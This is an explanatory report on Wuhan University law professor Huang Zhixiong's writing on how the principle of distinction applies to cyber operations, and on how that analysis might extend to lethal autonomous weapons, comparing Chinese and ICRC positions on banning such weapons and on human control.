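# Huang Zhixiong and the International Law of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems

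## Who Huang Zhixiong is and what he has written on weapons law

Huang Zhixiong (黄志雄) is a professor of international law at Wuhan University. He mainly studies how international law applies to cyber operations, in peacetime and in war. Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), a term from United Nations negotiations, are weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, though states still disagree about the exact definition. Autonomous weapons and cyber operations pose a similar legal problem because diplomats wrote most of the treaty rules on targeting in the 1970s or earlier, with soldiers, aircraft and artillery in mind. It is unclear how well those rules work when software carries out part of an attack.

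Huang has worked through that problem in some detail for cyber operations. His fullest study is *区分原则在网络背景中的适用* ("The Application of the Principle of Distinction in the Cyber Context"), written with Ying Yaohui, then a doctoral student at Wuhan. He seems to have done nothing comparable for autonomous weapons. Searches in Chinese and English found no article, talk or interview of his on autonomous weapons, or on military AI as a subject in its own right, though there could be a lecture that nobody put online. For now, anyone who wants to know his position has to infer it from his writing on cyber operations, and Huang has not endorsed that inference.

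### The law behind the debate

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how parties fight an armed conflict and protects people who are not fighting. It binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. A separate body of law, the *jus ad bellum*, governs whether a state may resort to force. Huang and Ying point out that Chinese textbooks generally treat "international humanitarian law", "law of war" and "law of armed conflict" as synonyms. A Chinese article that uses any of the three terms may therefore concern the same rules.

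Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, contains the most detailed of these rules on targeting. It also requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful. China acceded in September 1983 and is bound by the protocol as a treaty. The United States never ratified it and accepts only the rules in it that have become customary law.

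Distinction is the most basic targeting rule. Article 48 of the protocol requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. The International Court of Justice treated the principle as fundamental in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, and it also binds states that are not party to the protocol.

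Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Even if an ammunition truck is a lawful target, a commander may have to wait until it has left a crowded market before destroying it. The test is based on what the attacker could expect when deciding, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a violation.

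States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. According to *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治* (Zhu, Qiao and Su, 2023), a Chinese-language study of the coalitions in those talks, the debate began in 2014, and the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016 to continue it. States remain divided over how to define the weapons and how much control people must keep. Some participants preferred a narrower definition than the broad one in *红十字国际委员会关于自主武器系统的观点* (2016), a paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) submitted to the talks.

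In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on LAWS by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The American Society of International Law's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law* notes that the text mentions a possible two-tier approach, which would prohibit some of these systems and regulate the rest. The resolution does not bind states. These weapons, or close precursors of them, are already in use. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) observes that armed forces have used AI-enabled drones and targeting platforms with significant autonomous functions in recent conflicts.

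### From trade law to cyber operations

Huang came to this field from trade law. He earned three law degrees at Wuhan University, finishing his doctorate in 2002 with a thesis on development issues in the World Trade Organization, and has taught there since. In 2004 he also received a master's degree in international law and economics from the World Trade Institute in Bern. His English profile at Wuhan, which appears to date from about 2016, lists cyber security, climate change and China's place in the WTO among his interests. It calls him Luojia Chair Professor and credits him with more than fifty papers.

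His posts have changed since then. By September 2024 he was vice dean of the law school and director of the university's Institute for Cyberspace Governance, according to a China Daily (2024) report from a seminar in Beijing. Those titles may also be out of date, because Wuhan opened a separate School of International Law on 27 June 2026, as *Wuhan University expands legal education with dedicated international law school* (Liu and Liu, 2026) describes.

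Huang's most important credential in the law of weapons is his work on the Tallinn Manual 2.0. He belonged to the International Group of Experts that wrote the manual, and then led its translation into Chinese. Both versions came out in 2017. The manual, whose general editor was the American lawyer Michael Schmitt, sets out how its experts think existing international law applies to cyber operations. It does not bind states, but lawyers cite it constantly, including Huang. He does not agree with all of it. Huang and Ying adopt its definition of a cyber attack, for instance, but disagree with most of its experts on whether civilian data can count as a protected object.

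Schmitt is now co-leading a similar project for military AI, the West Point Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare. At a workshop in Singapore in April 2026, his co-leader, Sean Watts, said the Tallinn manuals inspired it. The project began with lethal autonomous weapons and now also covers other military AI, including tools that help commanders make decisions, according to NUS CIL's *AI Manual Workshop* (2026), a report from the National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law. The editors expect the work to run into 2027. Like the Tallinn manuals, the book will aim to clarify existing law rather than create new law. It should give lawyers a systematic restatement of the law on autonomous weapons, like the one Huang helped write for cyber operations.

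Huang's other long-running role is at the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO), an intergovernmental body that grew out of the 1955 Bandung Conference. AALCO set up a working group on international law in cyberspace in 2015. At its first meeting, in May 2016, the group elected Huang special rapporteur, the person who prepares its reports and drafts. Since 2019 he has led the drafting of a declaration of principles on the international law applicable to cyberspace. He presented the draft and member states' feedback in Bali in October 2023. At the group's next meeting, in Bangkok, he resubmitted the draft with explanatory notes and five suggestions to member states on participation and training, according to Wuhan University's *Professors from Law School participated in the 62nd Annual Session*.

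The Chinese government recommended him for that office, according to Wuhan University's *Chinese Expert was Elected the Special Rapporteur of AALCO Cyberspace International Law*, but his published view on applying IHL to cyberspace differs from the official line. In October 2019 the Chinese delegate told AALCO's annual session in Dar es Salaam that states should be very careful about discussing humanitarian law for "so-called" cyber war. The delegate argued that no cyber war should be permitted in the first place and that developing countries would be at a disadvantage in writing the rules.

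Huang and Ying quote this statement and find its caution understandable to a degree, but suggest that it may also be a way to delay while China lacks a coherent position. They think that no legal obstacle prevents IHL from applying, and that China will probably have to state a position even if it doesn't want to. This is reason enough not to use Chinese diplomats' statements to the CCW to fill the gap in Huang's work on autonomous weapons.

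### His publications on armed conflict

The record below covers his work on armed conflict and the Tallinn Manual, but not his writing on trade, cybercrime or internet governance.

| Year | Work | Publisher or journal |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | *Contemporary Issues in International Humanitarian Law*, co-edited with Yang Guo | China University of Political Science and Law Press |
| 2014 | "The Attribution Rules in ILC's Articles on State Responsibility", on their application to cyber operations | *Baltic Yearbook of International Law*, vol. 14 |
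| 2015 | "'Cyber Warfare' from the Perspective of International Law and China's Strategies" | *现代法学* (*Modern Law Review*), no. 5 |
| 2017 | Chinese translation of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, with others | Social Sciences Academic Press |
| 2019 | *网络空间国际规则新动向*, an edited volume of studies on the Tallinn Manual 2.0 | Social Sciences Academic Press |
| About 2021 | The article on distinction, with Ying Yaohui | *International Review of the Red Cross* |

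Of these books, only the 2013 volume is about IHL in general, and it came out a year before the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons began. The 2014 article is about attribution, the rules for when an act legally counts as an act of a state.

The 2015 article centres on the *jus ad bellum*, the law on when a state may resort to force. The subtitle in Chinese makes this clear, but the English title suggests a study of how to fight a cyber war lawfully. This focus limits the article's use for autonomous weapons, where most of the argument is about whom a weapon may hit once a war is under way. The law on resort to force would matter in rarer cases, such as deciding whether a state has used force against its neighbour if an autonomous drone it launched strays across the border and fires without being ordered to. Huang does not discuss such a case, and the rules he examined would at most be a starting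 point for one.

A second idea in the 2015 article carries over better. Huang and Ying cite the article, together with the 2019 volume, to explain that the term "cyber war" raises the question of whether attacks that use keyboards, mice, viruses and other malicious software as "weapons" could become, or have already become, a new form of war or a new means of fighting. If cyber war is only a new means of fighting, they reason, the existing law of war applies to it automatically. But they immediately add that the law is harder to apply in practice, because the digital battlefield differs so much from the traditional one that many rules need rethinking.

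The first half of that reasoning is easier to apply to autonomous weapons, because an armed drone is plainly a weapon whatever software steers it, while the status of a piece of code is debatable. Pan Kun of the Beijing Institute of Technology accordingly classes LAWS in law as weapons and equipment in the study *致命性自主武器的国际法规制研究*. The second half, about which rules need rethinking, remains as hard as it was for cyber operations, and the article with Ying is most useful on that question.

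That article began as a paper for a February 2019 symposium at Brigham Young University. Huang and Ying present it as the first by Chinese scholars devoted to the principle of distinction in cyber warfare. They conclude that the principle applies, although some traditional tests for telling combatants from civilians fit cyber warfare badly.

### Where AI appears in his work

Huang and Ying mention military AI only briefly in the distinction article. They report an observation by Zhu Lixin, a professor at the Chinese air force's engineering university, that the United States is building intelligence and surveillance systems on AI and quantum computing while buying smart bombs and swarms of unmanned aircraft. They use it to illustrate how much military equipment depends on machines that civilians also use. They do not discuss whether a swarm could itself comply with the rules on targeting.

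He came closer to the subject of autonomous weapons on 21 May 2026 in New Delhi, at a panel on civilians in cyber operations organised by AALCO and the ICRC. According to ICRC's *Civilians in cyber operations* (2026), Huang spoke first about private technology companies that supply services and infrastructure to the parties to a conflict, and how this complicates the rules on targeting. He then said that new tools combining AI with cyber techniques have greatly lowered the expertise a civilian needs to take part in attack or defence. In his view, this makes it more important to clarify how distinction and proportionality apply on the digital battlefield, and to examine whether new rules may be needed.

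These recent remarks show that Huang regards AI as a reason to re-examine the old rules. But he was discussing AI that helps a person join the fighting, whereas an autonomous weapon takes over a decision that a person in the fighting used to make. His openness to new rules for that kind of AI does not commit him to a new treaty on autonomous weapons.

Other Chinese lawyers have addressed autonomous weapons directly, so the gap is particular to Huang. ICRC (2019) published a Chinese perspective on its blog which proposes that states be held responsible if they manufacture and transfer AI weapons in breach of international law, and that they provide legal advisers to the designers and programmers. Pan argues that a complete ban on LAWS is hard to achieve and insufficiently justified. Pan would prefer better weapons review and a treaty to keep fully autonomous AI out of the ultimate command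 of armed forces. Huang may share some or none of these views.

Huang and Ying also write that, however the technology develops, a human being still carries out a malicious cyber act, even if all he appears to do is type and click. Huang's cyber work rests on this premise, which is harder to apply to autonomous weapons. A human being launches the weapon too, but may not know which target it will pick, and much of the law of targeting assumes that someone knows this.

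## How Huang applies the rules on targets to new technology

Huang and Ying's article appeared in English as *The application of the principle of distinction in the cyber context* in issue 913 of the *International Review of the Red Cross*. The drafters of the targeting rules mostly pictured opposing forces close enough to see each other. Huang and Ying ask how far those rules still work when nobody can tell who is at the computer.

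### Whether the old rules apply

Huang and Ying think that IHL applies to cyber operations, but they find China's caution partly understandable for two reasons. There is no widely recognised state practice of cyber attacks to reason from, and law tends to lag behind technology, so settling the rules too early could be a mistake. They also call the government's attitude "negative" in the English text but "conservative" (保守) in the Chinese version.

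States have disagreed even about whether to mention IHL by name. In 2015 a UN expert group on information security listed distinction among "international legal principles" without mentioning IHL. Huang and Ying report the view that this was a compromise for states, presumably including China, that did not want to refer to IHL directly. The next expert group failed to reach consensus, partly because of the same issue.

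As Huang and Ying had expected, China took a position on international law in cyberspace in October 2021, according to *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)*, a page from the CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn. But in the Chinese text on the Cyber Policy Portal, an online database, China asks states to handle the applicability of the law of armed conflict "with prudence". Huang and Ying had already quoted that phrase from an earlier Chinese submission, so the government seems to have changed its position little on the point that concerned them.

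This dispute hardly arises for autonomous weapons. Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025) describes a prevailing consensus among states that existing international law applies to military AI. The draft before negotiators in Geneva in December 2025, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), would allow LAWS to be used only in accordance with IHL, including distinction and proportionality. The draft is not binding, and a conference in November 2026 left open whether future measures will be, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). But there is little disagreement that a commander who uses such a weapon must follow the rule of distinction. The hard part is how to do so, and Huang and Ying's individual tests are more useful for that than their thesis.

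### What counts as an attack

Most of the targeting rules apply only to an "attack". Huang and Ying use the definition in the Tallinn Manual 2.0, which says a cyber attack is a cyber operation, offensive or defensive, that can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. They like this definition because it is based on effects instead of tools, so malware that wrecks a machine counts as an attack just as a bomb would.

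Huang and Ying have two reservations about the definition. Damage is hard to assess in practice, especially when most of it is indirect. The definition also leaves out operations that cause severe disruption without physical harm, a gap that has worried the ICRC too. States have not settled the matter, as the ICRC notes in a Chinese-language factsheet on cyber operations. Huang and Ying still use the definition, without proposing a replacement. Their later view that some data are objects would close part of the gap, since wiping protected data would then count as destroying an object.

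### Who may be attacked

Combatants may lawfully fight, and the enemy may attack them. An enemy that captures them must treat them as prisoners of war and may not prosecute them for fighting within the law. Huang and Ying find five conditions for this status in the Hague Regulations and the Geneva Conventions:

1. The group has a commander who is responsible for subordinates.
2. Its members have a fixed distinctive sign recognisable at a distance.
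3. They carry arms openly.
4. They obey the laws of war.
5. The group belongs to a party to the conflict.

Among the criteria for combatant status, Huang and Ying rank organisation, obedience to the law and belonging to a party above wearing a distinctive sign and carrying arms openly, which they regard as formal. A uniform shows an enemy whom to shoot at, but not when that enemy is at the other end of a network and can't see it. Some scholars have suggested marking the computers instead, as armed forces mark ships and aircraft. Huang and Ying reject this because it would in effect make any system connected to a marked computer a lawful target. Search bots could find the marked machines within minutes.

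Organisation, by contrast, still helps to decide real cases. Members of a patriotic hacking group may not know each other and can drop out of an operation without consequences, so such a group will rarely be organised enough to qualify. Its members have no immunity from prosecution, but they remain civilians, and the enemy may not attack them unless they take a direct part in hostilities. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that a person is a civilian.

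The article is less clear about what remains of the formal conditions. Huang and Ying do not want to delete them outright, but see little need to discuss them in relation to cyber warfare. Yet they conclude that cyber combatants must still distinguish themselves from civilians, but do not explain how.

Their starting point for civilians who join the fighting is the ICRC's 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities. Under that guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause enough harm, would cause that harm directly, and is designed to help one party to the conflict at another's expense.

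Huang and Ying insist that harm must be objectively likely, and object that the Tallinn experts would accept a merely intended effect. They compare the 2007 cyber attacks on Estonia with Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Had civilians carried out both during an international armed conflict, Stuxnet would have met the threshold of harm because it caused physical damage, while the attacks on Estonia caused only large-scale inconvenience. This comparison covers only physical harm, though. The ICRC guidance also counts harm to military operations, so a hacker who jams an army's network without damaging anything physically could still meet the threshold.

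The ICRC treats an act as direct participation only if it causes the harm in a single causal step. Huang and Ying find this too strict for cyber operations, where a knock-on effect may be the whole purpose. They prefer proximate cause: the harm must be a normal and natural consequence of the act, and the person must be able to foresee it. A civilian who only writes malware is not participating directly, even if he sends it to the army he supports. He may be participating directly if he writes it for a specific hostile act, and probably is if he runs it. The owner of a computer that hackers have secretly hijacked is not participating, because he has done nothing to help either side.

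They try to make this more precise with the "cyber kill chain", a model from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin that divides an attack into seven steps: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and action on objectives. They think it is hard to say that the attacker can foresee the damage during the first four steps, but likely that the attacker can from installation onwards. This division seems too neat, because a civilian who picks the target for a planned operation may know exactly what will follow. The ICRC guidance they quote treats sending tactical targeting information for an attack as direct participation, which may happen during reconnaissance.

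The rule on timing is also hard to apply to hackers, who often strike repeatedly at short intervals. A civilian loses protection only "for such time" as he participates. Huang and Ying admit that separating each strike from the next makes little operational sense, but they are sceptical of treating the whole series as one period of participation. That would hold an occasional participant to the standard for members of an armed group, whom the enemy may attack between operations.

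In *Will the centre hold?* (2023), Mačák, a legal adviser at the ICRC, also finds that civilian digital activity amounts to direct participation only in narrow circumstances. Mačák warns that growing civilian involvement puts people at risk and erodes the principle of distinction. Huang and Ying share the aim of protecting civilians, but their looser test of causation could make more civilians lawful targets.

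### Which objects may be attacked

Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Huang and Ying read both conditions strictly. They reject the view, which they attribute to US military manuals, that an object qualifies if it indirectly but effectively sustains the enemy's ability to fight, because almost everything online could do that. They also disagree with the claim in a Harvard manual on air and missile warfare that an object that meets the first condition will generally meet the second. Their counterexample is a communications network that an army relies on. If an attack destroys some of the network's paths, the data may take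 others, and the attacker gains little.

The ICRC makes the same point about undersea cables in its factsheet. The argument works well for networks because they are resilient, but it is weaker for a tank, where the Harvard manual's generalisation usually holds.

Strict conditions matter most for dual-use objects, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Huang and Ying cite an estimate that about 98 per cent of US government communications travel over civilian networks, but they warn that not all of this traffic is military. Dual-use objects have no special legal category, so an attacker must apply the same two conditions to them and presume civilian use in case of doubt.

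Data are the most disputed case. Most of the Tallinn experts did not consider data an object, since data are intangible and the ICRC's 1987 commentary describes an object as something visible and tangible. Huang and Ying think that at least essential civilian data should count as civilian objects. The ordinary meaning of a treaty's words can change, they argue, and a hospital's records should not lose protection because the hospital has replaced its paper files with digital ones. (The hospital is an illustration, but the point about paper files is theirs.)

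They concede that the treaty's language versions differ. The French word *bien* covers intangible property, but the Chinese *物体* generally means something that takes up space, which counts against treating data as objects. Michael Schmitt, the Tallinn Manual's editor, objects that treating all data as objects would go too far and restrict psychological operations that some states conduct regularly. Limiting the rule to essential data answers part of this objection but leaves open which data are essential.

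Zhu Yanxin, of China's National Defence University, proposes that data could be a military objective without being an object. Huang and Ying reply that, under the law, only persons and objects can be targets. The two conditions in Article 52(2) apply to objects, so Zhu's view would leave no test for deciding which data an army may attack.

They say very little about proportionality. A footnote defines it, and the main text notes that dual-use systems raise difficult questions about how it applies. They also assert that an attack on the whole internet would violate the principle, which few people would dispute. They offer no method for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, so there is almost nothing in their discussion of proportionality to extend to autonomous weapons.

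### A loitering munition near a town

The following example is this report's own, as is the extension of Huang and Ying's tests to it. A commander launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The munition may search for two hours over farmland and the edge of a town. Its software uses sensor data to look for vehicles with the size, shape and heat pattern of a truck-mounted rocket launcher. Nobody confirms the target before the munition dives.

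This is plainly an attack, since an explosive warhead is meant to destroy something. The two conditions for a military objective also apply, and Huang and Ying's insistence on a separate test of advantage becomes more important. A sensor profile may be good evidence that a vehicle is a rocket launcher, but it is poor evidence that destroying the vehicle now would bring any advantage, because a launcher that its crew abandoned last week may match the profile too. On their reading, someone has to establish the advantage separately, for example by confirming before launch that the launchers in the area are active. A lawyer who follows the Harvard manual would worry less about this.

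The presumption of civilian use in case of doubt is harder to apply to autonomous weapons. A soldier can hesitate, but an engineer has to set in advance how close a match must be before the munition strikes, and the treaty doesn't specify this threshold. Test results don't settle it either. Suppose, using invented figures, that the software correctly matches 95 of every 100 rocket launchers it scans and wrongly matches one of every 100 civilian lorries. The risk that a match is a lorry still depends on how many of each are on the road.

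| | Near the town | Open country |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket launchers scanned | 4 | 4 |
| Civilian lorries scanned | 200 | 5 |
| Expected correct matches | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Expected false matches | 2 | 0.05 |
| Share of matches that are civilian | about 34% | about 1% |

The same munition and software might be acceptable in open country but reckless near a town. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, claims in a policy paper that autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants in complex urban environments. If so, that is a strong reason not to use those weapons in cities, but it doesn't show that every use of them elsewhere is indiscriminate.

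According to the ICRC's factsheet, programmers can contain malware by confining it to a range of internet addresses, or by building in a switch that disables it at a set time or on command. The commander can likewise draw the search area away from the town, shorten the two hours or keep the ability to recall the munition.

Huang and Ying's ranking of the conditions for combatant status does not carry over to the people around the vehicle. They gave less weight to uniforms and openly carried arms because nobody can see these online. On a road, a camera may be able to detect both, but it cannot detect whether a group has a responsible commander or obeys the laws of war. These two formal conditions are therefore more useful than the others to a machine that relies on sensors.

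Direct participation is even harder for software to judge. If a farmer tows a rocket launcher into position and then drives home, his tractor looks the same on both trips, but he has lost his protection for at most one of them. The software would need to know what he was doing and for whom. Their treatment of programmers is easier to apply here. By analogy, a civilian who writes general target-recognition software is not participating directly, but one who tunes it for a strike that night may be.

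### Who acts when the munition dives

Their premise that a person always carries out the hostile act is still true of the launch, but it is less helpful for the choice of target. In the kill chain, a hacker identifies and selects the target in the first step, before delivering the weapon. The commander delivers the loitering munition first, and its software selects a particular vehicle perhaps an hour later. At launch, the commander can foresee that the munition will hit something that matches the profile, but not which vehicle it will hit or who will be standing next to it.

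Older homing weapons are a fair precedent where little except the intended target is likely to match. In 1943 the United States began using a torpedo that homed in on the sound of German submarines, and the crew that dropped it still carried out the attack. The precedent is much weaker near the town, where a third of the matches are lorries. The person has still acted, but has not made the distinction that Article 48 requires for the particular vehicle. Whether a more general choice of area, time and profile is enough is part of the dispute over human control. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) approaches the question of who answers for a wrongful strike through the responsibility of states.

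### Weighing the civilian harm

Proportionality needs a separate calculation because it concerns incidental harm from an attack on a lawful target. The lorries hit by mistake raise questions of distinction and precautions instead. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the munition has found a real rocket launcher. The commander estimates a 70 per cent chance that the launcher is on farmland with nobody nearby, and a 30 per cent chance that it is on the road at the edge of the town, where the explosion would kill two civilians.

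At launch, the expected harm is 0.3 × 2, or 0.6 civilian deaths. If the commander thinks that destroying the launcher would justify an expected loss of one civilian life, but not two, the launch passes that test. But if the munition finds the launcher on the road, the expected harm is now two deaths, and a person watching at that moment would have to call off the strike. Excluding the road from the search area would avoid these deaths, but reduce the chance of destroying the launcher to 70 per cent. The duty to take feasible precautions is a strong reason to exclude the road, unless the commander badly needs the extra chance of success.

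The calculation also depends on the commander being able to predict what the munition will do; otherwise the 30 per cent is little more than a guess. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) criticises negotiators for deleting language that would have required the effects of LAWS to be adequately predictable and explainable to those responsible for their use.

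Even perfect estimates would not show whether one death is too many. The commander chose the limit of one by judgment, and there is no accepted formula for weighing civilian lives against rocket launchers. The same expected deaths could be acceptable if the launcher is about to fire on a column of troops and excessive if it is out of ammunition. An engineer can program a limit into the munition, but somebody has to choose it, possibly hours before anyone knows which situation will apply.

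## What counts as an autonomous weapon and how much human control is required

The loitering munition in the example above is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, but China's proposed ban would not cover it. Huang has no view on record about how to define these weapons or how much control people must keep over them. The Chinese government's position is only context for his work.

### A broad definition and a narrow ban

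The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general description of a target, such as the shape and heat of a type of vehicle. The definition appears in the ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, published in October 2025 and reissued that December with an executive summary.

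A weapon does not need AI to count as autonomous. The ICRC includes mines, some loitering munitions and close-in weapon systems, such as the automatic guns that defend ships against incoming missiles. It excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves and software that only advises commanders.

The definition is deliberately broad. The ICRC argued in its 2016 paper that covering some existing weapons lets states judge new technology by real examples. By contrast, China's paper for a CCW review conference that year, *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation*, noted that most states denied autonomous weapons existed, and argued that states had to settle the definition before discussing anything else.

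China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which a treaty should ban, and acceptable ones, which states should regulate. China would ban a weapon only if it has all five characteristics in the table below. The last column applies them to an anti-vehicle mine with a simple pressure fuse. This is only one plausible reading, because China doesn't apply them to particular weapons.

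| Characteristic | What China means by it | Does the mine have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | A sufficient lethal payload | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Yes, once soldiers have laid it |
| Impossibility of termination | No way to end the operation once it has started | Arguably, if nobody can switch it off remotely |
| Indiscriminate killing | Killing and maiming regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | Arguably, since a bus can set it off as well as a tank |
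| Evolution | Learning from the environment and expanding its functions beyond human expectations | No |

The mine may have four of the five characteristics, but the ban does not cover it because it does not learn. Under the ICRC's definition, it is a crude autonomous weapon.

Yet the mine isn't "acceptable" under China's definition either, because people must always control an acceptable weapon and be able to suspend it at any time. China does not explain what should happen to weapons that fit neither category. It may mean that nobody should use them. More likely, each state could regulate them as it sees fit, because China warns against general prohibitions and wants countries to choose their own measures. It calls for "tiered and categorized" regulation but does not define the tiers.

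China presents its five characteristics as a test for a ban and leaves the definition of LAWS open, so they are better compared with the ICRC's proposed ban than with its definition. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. That ban would probably cover weapons that go on learning after launch. The ICRC therefore treats something close to China's fifth characteristic as enough for a ban, while China would require the other four as well.

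The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. Its main reason is that a person's legal status can change within seconds. To a sensor, a soldier who lays down his rifle and raises his hands may look much like one about to shoulder his rifle and fire. Even a camera that could recognise uniforms would not solve this problem, because a surrendering soldier still wears his. China suggests that negotiators distinguish anti-personnel from anti-equipment weapons, but its proposed ban does not depend on the distinction.

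### China's case for a narrow ban

Part of China's argument is that broader talks would cause more disagreement among states and achieve less, because much of the technology has civilian as well as military uses. China also says that the CCW was never intended to prohibit all conventional weapons.

It also argues that autonomy is not harmful in itself. China divides an attack into observation, orientation, decision and action, and a weapon that performs some of these steps autonomously will not necessarily strike indiscriminately. A reconnaissance drone, for example, may be highly autonomous without killing anyone. A general ban could therefore weaken legitimate defence and even restrict peaceful uses of the technology. However, the drone is a weak example against the ICRC, because the ICRC's definition also excludes it.

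China takes the 1995 CCW protocol on blinding laser weapons as its model. The ICRC also admires the protocol, because states banned the weapon before any army had used it in battle. But it is a better precedent for acting early than for a cumulative test, since it bans lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness without also requiring that they be impossible to switch off.

Critics object mostly to the requirement that a weapon meet all five criteria. Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum argues in his analysis for the Lieber Institute that this requirement excludes a wide range of emerging weapons, many of which China is developing. Some of these could still fail to distinguish civilians from combatants in practice. A simple count supports Mako's point. Among lethal weapons, the other four characteristics can be present or absent in 16 combinations, and China would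 ban only the one in which all four are present.

Even that one combination would already be mostly unlawful. Customary law prohibits weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, and a weapon that kills regardless of its target almost certainly fits that description. A treaty could still help by stopping states from developing such a weapon.

Chinese delegates to the expert group have said in interviews that they don't consider the test narrow. They think rapid progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. This reasonably answers the charge that the ban concerns imaginary weapons. It is less convincing on how easily a manufacturer could avoid the ban, since adding an off switch would be enough, even if the operator would never have time to use it.

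Mako thinks the position suits Beijing, which can support humanitarian principles without much restricting its own weapons programmes. In *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) offer an explanation that relies less on calculation. They agree that China supports a ban while promoting a narrow understanding of what it would cover, but they attribute this ambivalence to competing practices in the country's economy, science, defence and diplomacy. The two explanations are compatible, and under either one China has little reason to support a wider ban soon.

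### Control before launch and control afterwards

Many participants in the talks call for "meaningful human control", but they have not agreed on what it requires. Mako uses the phrase to mean that people keep sufficient oversight, judgment and accountability over critical functions, especially the choice of target. This definition leaves most of the disagreement unresolved because it does not specify what is sufficient. A person could exercise control by setting limits before launch, by watching the weapon while it operates, or by being able to stop it.

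The ICRC focuses mostly on the period before launch. It acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins, but argues that the attack begins on activation, since this is the last point at which a person can be sure of making the legal assessment. The commander cannot choose each target, so he must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, throughout the area where it operates and for as long as it is active.

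The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits. Its proposed treaty would limit how long the weapon operates, how large an area it covers and how many strikes it can make. The weapon could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. It could not attack a truck that soldiers have borrowed, because the truck is a lawful target only while they are using it.

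For the ICRC, choosing an area, a time and a target profile can therefore count as enough human judgment, but only if the choice is narrow. This is one possible answer to the problem that Huang and Ying's premise about human action faces when software picks the target, but Huang has not adopted it.

China is vaguer about what must happen before launch. It wants proper training for the people who develop and use the weapons, and "necessary human-machine interaction" throughout a weapon's life cycle, taking account of the environment and the weapon's characteristics. But it does not propose fixed limits on area, time or type of target. Its clearest requirement is that people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. According to Mako, this is closer to having a person "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene, than to requiring human approval of every target.

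Taken literally, China's requirement is stricter than the ICRC's in one respect. The ICRC wants users to be able to supervise and deactivate the weapon "to the maximum extent feasible", and would otherwise accept an effective mechanism that makes the weapon destroy or neutralise itself. A loitering munition that lost its radio link to jamming would fail China's test for an acceptable weapon, but could still meet the ICRC's requirement if it destroyed itself after a set time. But China probably does not mean to exclude every weapon that can lose its radio link, and it would leave enforcement to individual states anyway.

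The power to stop a weapon is also of little use unless someone has the time and information to use it. Suppose a ship's automatic gun detects a missile three kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second. The crew have ten seconds in which they can switch the gun off, but they can hardly study the target first. The gun still raises few legal problems on the open sea, because almost anything approaching that fast there will be a missile. The main safeguard is the crew's decision about where and when to turn the gun on.

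The munition near the town raises more problems. A rocket launcher is military by nature, so it passes the ICRC's test for the type of target. But the ICRC considers activating such a weapon an indiscriminate attack under existing law when civilian vehicles can reasonably be expected to trigger it. About a third of the expected matches are lorries, so the launch would be unlawful on that reading. China also requires acceptable weapons to comply with the principle of distinction, and might well reach the same result.

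If the sensors were perfect, the ICRC's proposed treaty would still forbid the launch because civilians are present, whereas China would leave the commander to weigh the expected harm under the rule of proportionality. The ICRC's rule is easier to apply and protects civilians if the sensors turn out to be worse than promised. But it could also rule out an accurate autonomous munition when the army would otherwise use less accurate artillery. The ICRC would reply that an army must take feasible precautions with whichever weapon it chooses, and this might rule out the artillery as well.

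### The talks after the November 2026 conference

China has said for years that it supports a binding treaty, but only when conditions are "ripe" or "mature". Mako takes this to mean that states must first agree on definitions and scope. On 6 November 2025, China abstained when a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution urging states to complete the elements of an instrument. The resolution received 156 votes in favour, and the United States and Russia were among those that voted against it.

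China (2025) submitted another working paper to the CCW on 27 November, this time without a definition or the five characteristics. It called the convention the most appropriate forum for discussing LAWS, supported the expert group's existing mandate and stressed consensus. Mako found China's test unchanged in its contributions to the expert group's 2025 sessions, and its omission from this paper doesn't mean that China has abandoned it.

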